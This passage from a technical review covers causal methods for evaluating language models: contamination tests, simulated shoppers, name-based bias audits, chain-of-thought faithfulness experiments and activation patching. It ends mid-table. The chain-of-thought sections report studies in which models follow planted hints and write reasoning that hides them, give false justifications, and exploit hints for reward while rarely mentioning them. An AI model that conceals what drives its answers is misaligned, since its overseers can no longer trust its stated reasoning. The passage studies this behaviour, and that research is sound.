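Some CLadder variants are flawed too. One printed example gives the chance of an alarm ringing for people who do and do not drink coffee, then ends with "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" "Drinking" has become X2, but "drink" is unchanged earlier in the question, so the model has to infer that they refer to the same thing. Yu and Zhou acknowledge the awkward grammar but argue that it cannot explain the overall pattern.

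Part of their case is that the drop disappears where it should. On CLadder questions that already used made-up words, placeholders made almost no difference, and on questions about plain correlations average accuracy rose by 0.4 points (95% interval −0.9 to +2.1). But the models scored near chance on the made-up words even before the change, and they averaged 50.8% on the correlation questions, where guessing yes or no would give about 50%. They had little accuracy above chance to lose, so these controls cannot rule out that placeholders make questions harder in general.

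The change in accuracy also varied with the subject. Accuracy fell by an average of 21.3 points for stories about vaccines but rose by 8.8 points for stories about water. This variation is better evidence that real-world associations matter, although some subjects have few questions and the results differ widely between models.

Yu and Zhou told the large models to give only an answer, so the main results cover answers without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, showed smaller drops of 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. This comparison is less certain because about 20% of its outputs contained no usable answer.

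### What a drop can identify

The researchers' edit to the query causes the drop in accuracy, so the drop is not evidence of the hidden confounder in the prompting papers' graphs. Identifying which part of the edit caused it is harder, because new numbers may be harder to work with, a missing option changes the task, and a placeholder can remove meaning. To attribute a drop to memorisation, researchers need to show that the same edit lowers accuracy less on comparable questions that the model has not seen. The same caution applies when they use altered questions to evaluate a correction, because a prompt that makes hard variants easier would also reduce the drop.

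A small drop in accuracy does not rule out contamination either. GPT-4o may have seen many GSM8K problems in training and learned a method that works just as well with new numbers. Its steady accuracy shows only that it did not depend on the original numbers.

Removal tests have a different limit. They measure what a model can do without the question, so they don't show how it answers when it has the question. With the questions restored, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of 400 of the Ukrainian items left after filtering. It may have reached many of those answers by reading the question, even where it could have found them from the options alone.

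In the worked example, U represented whether a question belonged to a widely copied family. A model's ability to complete truncated questions or reproduce hidden options is a rough measure of this. Researchers could use it to split a test set, then compare the drop on questions the model seems to have seen with the drop on the rest. Ovcharov made a similar comparison for blind accuracy and found no difference, but the result was imprecise because there were only 309 questions.

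## Experiments where changing one detail changes unstated assumptions

Researchers also vary prompts to estimate how something affects a decision, such as how price affects purchases or how an applicant's race affects a hiring recommendation. They change one detail and attribute any change in the answer to that detail. But a model may infer other things from the detail, such as what rival products cost or how wealthy the applicant is, and those inferences can also change the answer.

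### Simulated shoppers

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to play a grocery store customer. They took one top-selling product from each of 40 categories and asked whether the customer would buy it at each of 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price, sampling 50 answers per product and price. Each prompt gave a single price and did not mention an experiment.

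For comparison, they put similar questions to a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and excluded nine of them under rules set in advance. Each person considered all 40 products at randomly chosen prices. As prices rose, fewer people said they would buy. The model's purchase rate rose at first and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded, which taken literally means that shops could sell more of a cheap product by raising its price.

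In separate prompts, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the purchase question left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also guessed that the customer had paid more last time, that a competing product cost more and that more days remained before the product expired. These guesses are reasonable for ordinary shopping, where an expensive shop tends to charge more for everything, but an experiment on price should hold these conditions constant.

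An invented example shows how such guesses distort a demand curve. Suppose that raising the price by $1 lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, and that a $1 rise in the competitor's price raises that chance by 6 points. If the model assumes that the competitor charges 80 cents more for every extra dollar, the simulated drop is only 10 − 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 points. If the model also treats a very low price as a sign that the product is about to expire, the curve could slope upwards at low prices.

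This is a plausible explanation for the odd curve, but the separate prompts do not prove it, because the guesses they elicit may not affect the model's answers about whether to buy.

### What randomising the price leaves open

The experimenters set the prompt, so its wording caused the change in the model's answers. But Gui and Toubia want to know how price would affect purchases if everything else about the shop stayed the same.

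Let x stand for the conditions that the prompt leaves out. The quantity they want and the one the model gives are

Wanted: Σ_x P(A | q, x) P(x)

Given: Σ_x P(A | q, x) P(x | q).

These have the same form as the adjusted and unadjusted rates in back-door adjustment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for simulated people, whose unstated traits can change with the experimental condition. In the world that the training text describes, x is a confounder because the type of shop affects both prices and purchases, but when the model answers, x is a mediator because the model infers it from the prompt. Assigning prices at random cannot separate the price from what it implies, since the same words convey both. Human respondents may draw similar inferences, but their income and past purchases do not change with the price on the form.

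Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. They define a prompting strategy as a rule that turns each question into a prompt, and call it ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. For example, "The product is priced at $5" could be used to ask what a customer would do if someone set the price at $5, or what customers do where the price happens to be $5. No model, however capable, can answer both questions correctly, because it receives the same prompt for each.

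The one-line proof is hard to dispute, but it does not show which question a model is answering, or that the model would answer a clearer prompt correctly. Only experiments with clearer prompts can provide evidence that ambiguity distorts the demand curve.

### Listing conditions or revealing the design

Stating the missing conditions is an obvious remedy, but it may distort the model's choices. Analysts studying people can record someone's income and adjust for it after the person has chosen, whereas an income stated in a prompt is part of the model's input, and the model may give it more weight than a real shopper would. When Gui and Toubia stated that a competitor of Coca-Cola cost $8.26, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost that much or less and never when it cost more, even though real shoppers often don't know what the alternative costs.

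They then tested longer lists of traits, using a panel of people who had answered the same purchase questions and many others about themselves. They measured error as the average gap between simulated and actual purchase rates. With 14 demographic traits in the prompt, the error was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097, but it rose back to about 0.20 as they added more traits, such as financial literacy and environmental attitudes. They suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. Since they added the traits in only one order, the increase could also be due to particular traits.

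Their preferred remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. Researchers usually hide the design from human participants, who might otherwise behave as they think the researchers want. The revised prompt asks the model to predict the answer of a customer who sees one price, drawn at random from a stated range, and does not know about the randomisation. This prompt reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% for every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1.

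For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. All 12 lists of traits gave lower errors than that, although the comparison is rough because it uses two different samples of people.

The revised prompt also changed more than the description of the design. The original told the model that it was a customer, and the new one told it that it was an expert in predicting customer behaviour. The price range also reveals the regular price, which is its midpoint. Either change could improve the predictions even if the model ignored the randomisation, so the comparison has the same weakness as the experiments it is meant to fix. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with software that improves prompts automatically, because it often changes several features at once.

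Gui and Toubia also trained GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some runs they added 10,000 Amazon purchase records, which leave out decisions not to buy. The table gives the error for each combination of training and test prompt.

| Training | Tested with ordinary prompt | Tested with design revealed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
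| Survey, ordinary prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design revealed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, ordinary prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design revealed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on human answers helped far more than revealing the design. Revealing it mattered most when the training data included the Amazon records, perhaps because it helped the model tell the two sources apart.

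Lin and colleagues propose a way to choose which traits to list. In one experiment, a simulated user of known age and sex talks to an assistant that either praises or criticises a book, then says how likely they are to read it. As a negative control, the researchers also ask about traits the conversation could not have changed, such as race. Answers to these control questions differed between the two conditions for most of the six models tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash, so the models were simulating different people in the two conditions.

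To correct this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about further traits, pick one set of answers and add it to the description in both conditions. In their survey experiments, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the two groups less alike for several models. Adding answers to questions closely related to the topic usually made them more alike. The estimated effects also became stable, but they could still be wrong, because there were no human results to compare them with.

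### Names that signal more than race

Auditors often test a model for discrimination by giving it the same application under different names. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers identical résumés with White-sounding or Black-sounding names. Assigning names at random isolates the effect of the name, but the name may convey more than race.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their audit. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also rated Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of cases, but never rated White-coded names that way. They judged 95% of Hispanic-coded names to belong to people born abroad. A model that treats these names differently could be responding to race, class or national origin.

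Names can also signal age, region and, in India, caste. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested favoured popular names and names associated with women, older people and White people, and it estimates each attribute's contribution with a statistical model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed evidence from India. One study found that models shortlisted more applicants with dominant-caste names, while another found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

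A second signal distorts an audit only if it also affects the decision. Abdullah X (2026, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*) tested this with ten Chilean surnames associated with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. Eight models divided 100 probability points among levels of school or university prestige for a person with each surname. The elite names received 6 to 62 more points for high status than the common ones. They also received more high-status points than the rare names in all eight models, so rarity alone does not explain the result.

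The same models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with identical evidence under each surname. For five models, the results ruled out a difference between elite and common names as large as a tenth of a standard deviation. These included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had associated surnames with status most strongly. The results for the other three were less precise but showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The main profiles stated how much weight each kind of evidence should get, which may have limited the effect of surnames. Still, the study shows that a model can associate a name with class without using that association in a decision. The guesses about competing prices might likewise not affect a model's decisions.

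Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several cues that a user was Black or White, including names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues produced racial differences in opposite directions. An audit that used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time.

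One reason is that the cues also change other features of the text. For instance, using African American Vernacular English lowered the prompts' measured reading level, while including earlier conversations raised it. When asked, OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its advice than in the other two models' advice. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues, reporting the results for each and checking what else each cue conveys.

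Auditors can also choose names that differ in only one of these respects. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) tests the effect of gender in Chile with names that don't strongly signal social class, such as Carolina and Rodrigo.

Some apparent effects of names may not reflect any attribute of the person. Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as a baseline and found that, for a fair comparison, a paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under study. When paraphrases changed 60% of a medical prompt instead of 5%, the share of altered answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. With matched paraphrases as the baseline, none of the 14 demographic differences they re-examined in DiscrimEval, a benchmark of high-stakes decisions, was statistically significant, although some looked large without this comparison. This baseline can show that a name matters more than an ordinary edit,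 but it cannot separate the effects of race and class because a paraphrase changes neither.

Morla and colleagues found a statistical error in an earlier draft of their own audit. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. Chance alone makes the first gap about 2.25 times the second on average, which explained most of the 2.4 ratio they had taken as evidence of bias. In the corrected analysis, only small differences in hiring scores remained, and White male names scored lowest.

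The form of the question can also affect the answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as changing their names.

### Rewrites that change more than one attribute

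To change an attribute such as tone or length, researchers often ask a language model to rewrite a text and leave everything else the same. The model may correct typos or tidy the style anyway. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how these extra changes affect tests of reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. They rewrite the text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

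They tested the method on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, so that the two features went together. One review received these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

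Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero, because neither has typos. Across the set, the estimate from a single rewrite became less accurate as the number of typos increased, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to widely used reward models, the apparent preference for long responses shrank considerably.

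Their proof that the method works assumes that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score independently of the attribute. Correcting typos fits the first assumption because the rewriter does it in both directions, but changes that come from a stereotype do not fit it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites earlier work in which counterfactual versions of texts also changed people's professions, and proposes keeping chosen concepts fixed while generating the new version. If a rewriter turned a male surgeon into a female nurse and then back, the two rewrites would still differ in both gender and profession. Swapping names has the same problem, because changing a Black-coded name to a White-coded one and back would change the perceived class each time.

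## Experiments on whether the chain of thought determines the answer

Two of the front-door conditions are that the query affects the answer only through the chain of thought and that no hidden factor influences the chain of thought. Both concern what a model does once it has the prompt, so researchers can test them by editing the written reasoning or by adding a known influence to the prompt.

Most researchers who run these experiments want to know whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. The front-door formula instead requires that the reasoning influence the answer. A chain of thought can determine the answer without revealing why the model wrote that reasoning, or accurately describe how the model reached the answer without affecting it.

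### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question and altered them in four ways:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there.
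- They had a language model reword the beginning of the chain without seeing the question.
- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.

The table's last two columns show the approximate share of altered chains that led to a different answer, averaged over the points where the researchers made the change.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer differs after a cut | Answer differs after a mistake |
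|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC, harder questions | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC, easier questions | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The full chain of thought changed the answer the model would have given without it more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA. Greater dependence on the reasoning did not always improve accuracy much. LogiQA ranked second for dependence but gained only one point of accuracy.

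With dots in place of the reasoning steps, the model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately, so the extra computation that a longer text allows does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the steps barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the model used their content and not information hidden in their phrasing.

Larger models relied on the reasoning less. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter one did. In a separate test on addition, models also relied on the steps less when the sums were easier. A model that can solve a problem directly needs written steps less, so results for a task may not carry over to a stronger model.

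### Answers available before the reasoning

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning, mostly on tasks where written reasoning helps little, such as commonsense questions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length changed their answer in 24% of cases, about as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models (25%). Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, changed theirs in 65%. Training a model to write long reasoning therefore does not guarantee that its answers will depend on that reasoning.

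Question difficulty also matters for large reasoning models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at many points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On MMLU, these forced answers often matched the eventual answer from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the forced answers began near chance and improved gradually.

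Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the partial reasoning and report which answer, if any, it had reached. If each step informs the model as much as it informs a reader, the forced answers and these reports should gain accuracy at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185, so some of its reasoning on hard questions may also have added little.

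Attempts to read answers from a network's internal activity give mixed results. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would use a software tool. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested a smaller reasoning model on multiple-choice questions, using a weaker method of reading its activity. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, this method identified the letter of the model's final answer 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter.

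Even when a model could answer before finishing its reasoning, it may still take its final answer from the steps it writes out. Truncation removes the later steps, so it cannot show whether the model uses them when they are present.

### Keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt

To test whether the prompt affects the answer without going through the reasoning, researchers need to keep the reasoning the same and change the prompt. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, did this by adding to the prompt a sentence such as "I think the correct answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In a second test, they kept the prompt the same and corrupted the reasoning, for example by replacing its numbers with random ones. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the method to DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy in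 each condition.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo: normal | Random reasoning | Wrong suggestion | DeepSeek-R1: normal | Random reasoning | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.2% | 76.4% | 22.8% | 99.6% | 27.8% | 97.8% |
| Multiplication | 45.4% | 0.0% | 41.2% | 99.0% | 65.2% | 98.2% |
| GSM8K | 74.2% | 1.8% | 74.6% | – | – | – |
| MATH-500 | – | – | – | 96.2% | 85.8% | 96.0% |
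| ProofWriter (deduction) | 52.0% | 42.7% | 50.3% | 89.3% | 79.3% | 88.7% |
| FOLIO (deduction) | 58.8% | 49.5% | 56.3% | 79.9% | 63.7% | 79.4% |
| LogiQA | 48.0% | 44.0% | 43.3% | 80.7% | 74.0% | 81.2% |

On addition, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were unaffected by the corrupted steps but usually wrong after a wrong suggestion, even with its correct reasoning intact. On GSM8K, its answers followed the reasoning and not the suggestion. Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and sorted the 24 combinations by which effects were statistically significant. The answer depended on the reasoning alone in only four combinations, on both the reasoning and the instructions in ten, on the instructions alone in five and on neither in five.

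DeepSeek-R1 comes closer to what the front-door formula requires. Its answers depended on the reasoning in all six tasks, and a wrong suggestion had a significant effect only on addition, where it lowered accuracy by less than two points. Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, because models trained only by distillation did not show it.

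However, these experiments vary only the instructions around the question, whereas the query in the prompting papers includes both the instructions and the question. Bao and colleagues suggest that when neither the instructions nor the reasoning affects the answer, the model may be answering directly from the question, which the front-door formula does not allow. The model could also do this to a lesser extent in the other combinations.

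The classification is also unstable. GPT-4's answers on GSM8K were classified as depending on reasoning alone in 2024, but on neither in 2025, when random reasoning lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. For DeepSeek-R1, Fu and colleagues corrupted the steps in the final response but left the long thinking text before them intact. When they corrupted the thinking text instead, accuracy barely changed. In each test the model could rely on the intact text, so neither test shows what happens when the whole chain of thought is wrong.

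Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes on the same scale. They added a hint pointing to a particular option, and recorded the probability p that the model gave that option. Let x be the original prompt and c the reasoning written for it, and let x_h and c_h be the prompt with the hint and the reasoning written for that. The two effects are

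Direct: average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Through the reasoning: average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

If the chain of thought carried the whole effect of the hint, the direct effect would be zero. When the hint was a professor's opinion, three small models showed a clear effect through the reasoning on all three benchmarks, and often a direct effect of similar size. When the hint was an answer key in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger. When the hint was a black square beside one option, matching the squares that marked correct answers in the demonstrations, the effect through the reasoning was larger. The relative size of the two effects therefore depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the task and the model.

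### Text the model would not write

Corrupted reasoning is unusual text, and a model may treat it differently from reasoning it wrote itself. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) studied solutions from GSM8K, which end with a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 points. When Garcia removed only the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points.

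Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. But when the models wrote their own reasoning, they settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Small models may therefore work through a problem as they write but copy the stated answer when given a finished solution.

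When a model copies its final answer from the end of its chain of thought, the reasoning still affects the answer. But such a chain of thought is a trivial mediator, because it already contains the outcome it is supposed to explain. Anything that biased the answer must have acted before the model wrote the line stating it.

Changing a model's reasoning can also have large effects outside question answering. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control vehicles and robots. Replacing a model's reasoning with an incorrect version reduced its score on a navigation task from 72.1% to 11.8%. In driving and robot manipulation, models that acted first and explained afterwards outperformed models that reasoned first, although the two kinds also differed in training.

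The front-door formula is a reason for caution about such tests, because it weights each chain of thought by how likely the model is to write it. A chain full of random digits has almost no weight, so we learn little about the sum from the model's response to it. A large drop shows that the answer can depend on the text, but not how much it normally does. Zaman and Srivastava's comparison is more natural because the model wrote both chains, although one of them is paired with a prompt that did not produce it.

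### Hints as stand-ins for a hidden factor

The formula also fails if the hidden factor influences the reasoning. To test for this, researchers can use a hint in place of a memorised answer, which they cannot add to a finished model. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using demonstrations and suggestions that pointed to a particular answer. Models such as GPT-3.5 followed these cues and wrote justifications that never mentioned them.

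Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give an example about a culture once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose "Mississippian". It switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt included a Stanford professor's preference for that answer. The reason given in one response was that the professor's choice deserved respect. The only reason given in another was a claim that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

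Chua and Evans looked at cases where the professor's opinion changed the answer, and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged its influence. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's corresponding model without reasoning training. Acknowledgement was rarer for other cues. R1 described the influence of the black squares 25% of the time, and none of the models did well at acknowledging the influence of a user asking "Are you sure?"

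Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

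Young then tested 12 open models on 498 questions with similar hints, which changed the answer to the suggested option in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%), but model size predicted the rate poorly. Models acknowledged a claim about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time and a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time.

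These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's, partly because the hints were more explicit. For the professor hint, one way of classifying the responses gave an average of 97.3% across the models. The other, in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 53.9%.

For the front-door formula, a high rate of acknowledgement is no better than a low one. The hint has plainly shaped any reasoning that cites the professor, and it may also have shaped reasoning that doesn't mention it, as in the false claim about the Hohokam. Zaman and Srivastava's results support this, because they measured the hint's effect through reasoning that did not mention it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues likewise found that in some distilled models, reasoning that left out the hint still moved the model towards the suggested answer.

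A hint is part of the query, and the experimenter decides when to add it, so these experiments do not create confounding. They show what would happen if a similar influence varied with the source of a question. A remembered solution could well have the same effect, since Ruis and colleagues found that training documents also influence the chain of thought.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues that a model's initial preference for an answer is a common cause of several features of its reasoning. When this preference was strong, models mostly kept their initial answer. The preference breaks one of the formula's conditions whether it comes from the query itself or from other wording in the question, because it either bypasses the reasoning or shapes both the reasoning and the answer.

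### Errors at the last step

Zhang and colleagues claim that models often go wrong only at the last step. They support this with a figure showing examples from LLaMA3-8B on sentiment analysis, arithmetic and questions that combine several facts, but they do not count how often such errors occur. In the caption, they also say that bias from the training text leads models to write incoherent chains of thought. This implies an arrow from the hidden factor to the reasoning, but their graph has no such arrow.

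Bao and colleagues checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. In 200 GSM8K problems, they found no case where GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 reasoned correctly and then answered incorrectly, or the reverse. Wrong answers on those problems therefore came from mistakes in the reasoning. On addition, reasoning and answers often disagreed, mostly because the model reached the right sum after incorrect steps. This happened in more than 60% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's incorrect chains and 74% of GPT-4's.

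These are older models and the tasks are narrow, so errors at the last step may be common in newer models or on other tasks. To support the claim, researchers would need to mark the first mistake in a large sample of chains and show that it usually comes at the end. Even then, a bias could have produced a correct early step.

### Which tasks come closest

The chain of thought is most plausible as a mediator on problems that a model cannot solve without writing out the steps. For the models in these studies, such problems included multiplication, algebra and graduate-level science. The chain of thought is a poor mediator for factual recall, easy multiple-choice questions and many commonsense tasks, where the model often has its answer before it starts to reason. A stronger model may not need written steps on a problem where a weaker one does, so researchers have to check each combination of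 model and task.

Even on hard problems, where the answer depends on the reasoning, this dependence meets only one of the formula's requirements. The formula is meant to remove any influence of U on the answer that bypasses the reasoning. If the answer depends almost entirely on the reasoning, little of U's influence can bypass it, and any remaining bias must act through the reasoning, where the formula cannot remove it.

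The formula works only if the phrase under study affects the answer solely through the reasoning, and the wording that carries U affects the answer without changing the reasoning. None of these experiments has found such a division, and the hints that Zaman and Srivastava tested often affected the answer both through the reasoning and directly.

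## Interventions inside the network

The front-door formula is meant for confounders that can't be measured, but what can be measured depends on access to the model. Researchers who see only prompts and answers have to guess what happens in between, while those who have the weights can read every activation (the numbers the network computes on the way to its next token), overwrite any of them, and let the computation continue. If a latent concept or an early conclusion inside the model shapes its answers, as Zhang and colleagues propose, these researchers can look for it in the activations.

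Any variable researchers found inside the network would be a mediator, because the prompt determines the activations. But it could carry information about a common cause outside the network, such as whether a test question had circulated before the model was trained.

### Patching one activation

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates activation patching with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment has four steps:

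1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and record the probability of "Paris".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. The later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the new probability of "Paris" with the one from step 2.

If "Paris" becomes much more likely, the copied activations are enough to produce that answer in the new context. Researchers repeat the experiment across layers, tokens and pairs of prompts to find where the information is.

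Patching studies often report how much of the gap between two prompts a patch closes, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) does. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 after the Eiffel Tower prompt, 0.02 after the Colosseum prompt, and 0.60 after the Colosseum prompt with the patch. The patch closes (0.60 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 66%, of the gap.

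Any disturbance can change an answer, so a patch needs a control. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copied activations from prompts that spelled out a constraint into prompts that only implied it. It counted a patch as successful only if the patch multiplied the odds of the right answer over the shortcut answer by more than about 2.7 and had a smaller effect on prompts without the constraint. It also tested activations from mismatched prompts.

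### Direct and indirect effects

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a change into the part that passes through a chosen mediator and the part that does not. Let p(x, m) be the probability of "Paris" for prompt x when the chosen activations have the values m. Write e for the Eiffel Tower prompt, c for the Colosseum prompt, and m_e and m_c for the activations each produces. Then

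Total effect: p(e, m_e) − p(c, m_c)

Indirect effect: p(c, m_e) − p(c, m_c)

Direct effect: p(e, m_c) − p(c, m_c).

Zaman and Srivastava's comparison of hints has the same form, with the written reasoning as the mediator. In the invented example, the total effect is 0.88 and the indirect effect is 0.58. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt with the activations from the Colosseum prompt. If "Paris" then has a probability of 0.50, the direct effect is 0.48.

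The two parts add up to 1.06, more than the total, because each route can produce much of the answer without the other. An experiment that only removes activations can therefore understate their effect. Removing the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.40, while adding them to the Colosseum prompt raises it by 0.58. If the other route were strong enough, removal would have no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the activations play no part.

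In studies of people, mediation analysis requires the assumption that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. Inside a network, this assumption is unnecessary because the experimenter can set the mediator and rerun the rest of the computation exactly. This is a large advantage over the front-door formula, although each result applies only to the prompts and activations tested.

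### Correct answers by different routes

A correct answer does not show that a model recalled the fact. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may know where Lindgren was born or may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, 2024) re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier researchers had used to argue that models recall facts in their middle layers. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on surface cues, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

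The researchers built separate sets of prompts for recall, surface cues and guesses, for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. The prompts for surface cues used invented names, so no model could have memorised anything about them. The researchers corrupted the activations for the name, then restored them one place at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back.

The middle layers at the end of the name mattered most for recalled facts, as the earlier work had found, while late layers at the end of the prompt were critical for surface cues and guesses. The sets also differ in other ways, such as how familiar the names are, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of mechanism. It does show that an average over correct answers can mix several mechanisms.

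### A direction for reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a much broader claim. They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and questions that call for recall, such as those in PopQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o sorted the questions of a third benchmark, MMLU-Pro, into the two types. At a given layer, let h(x) be the activations at the last token of question x. The direction is the difference between the two averages,

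r = mean of h(x) over reasoning questions − mean of h(x) over recall questions.

To intervene, they replaced h(x) with h(x) + αr, using a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative α for recall questions. They tuned the size of α on separate validation questions. The table shows accuracy before and after the intervention.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
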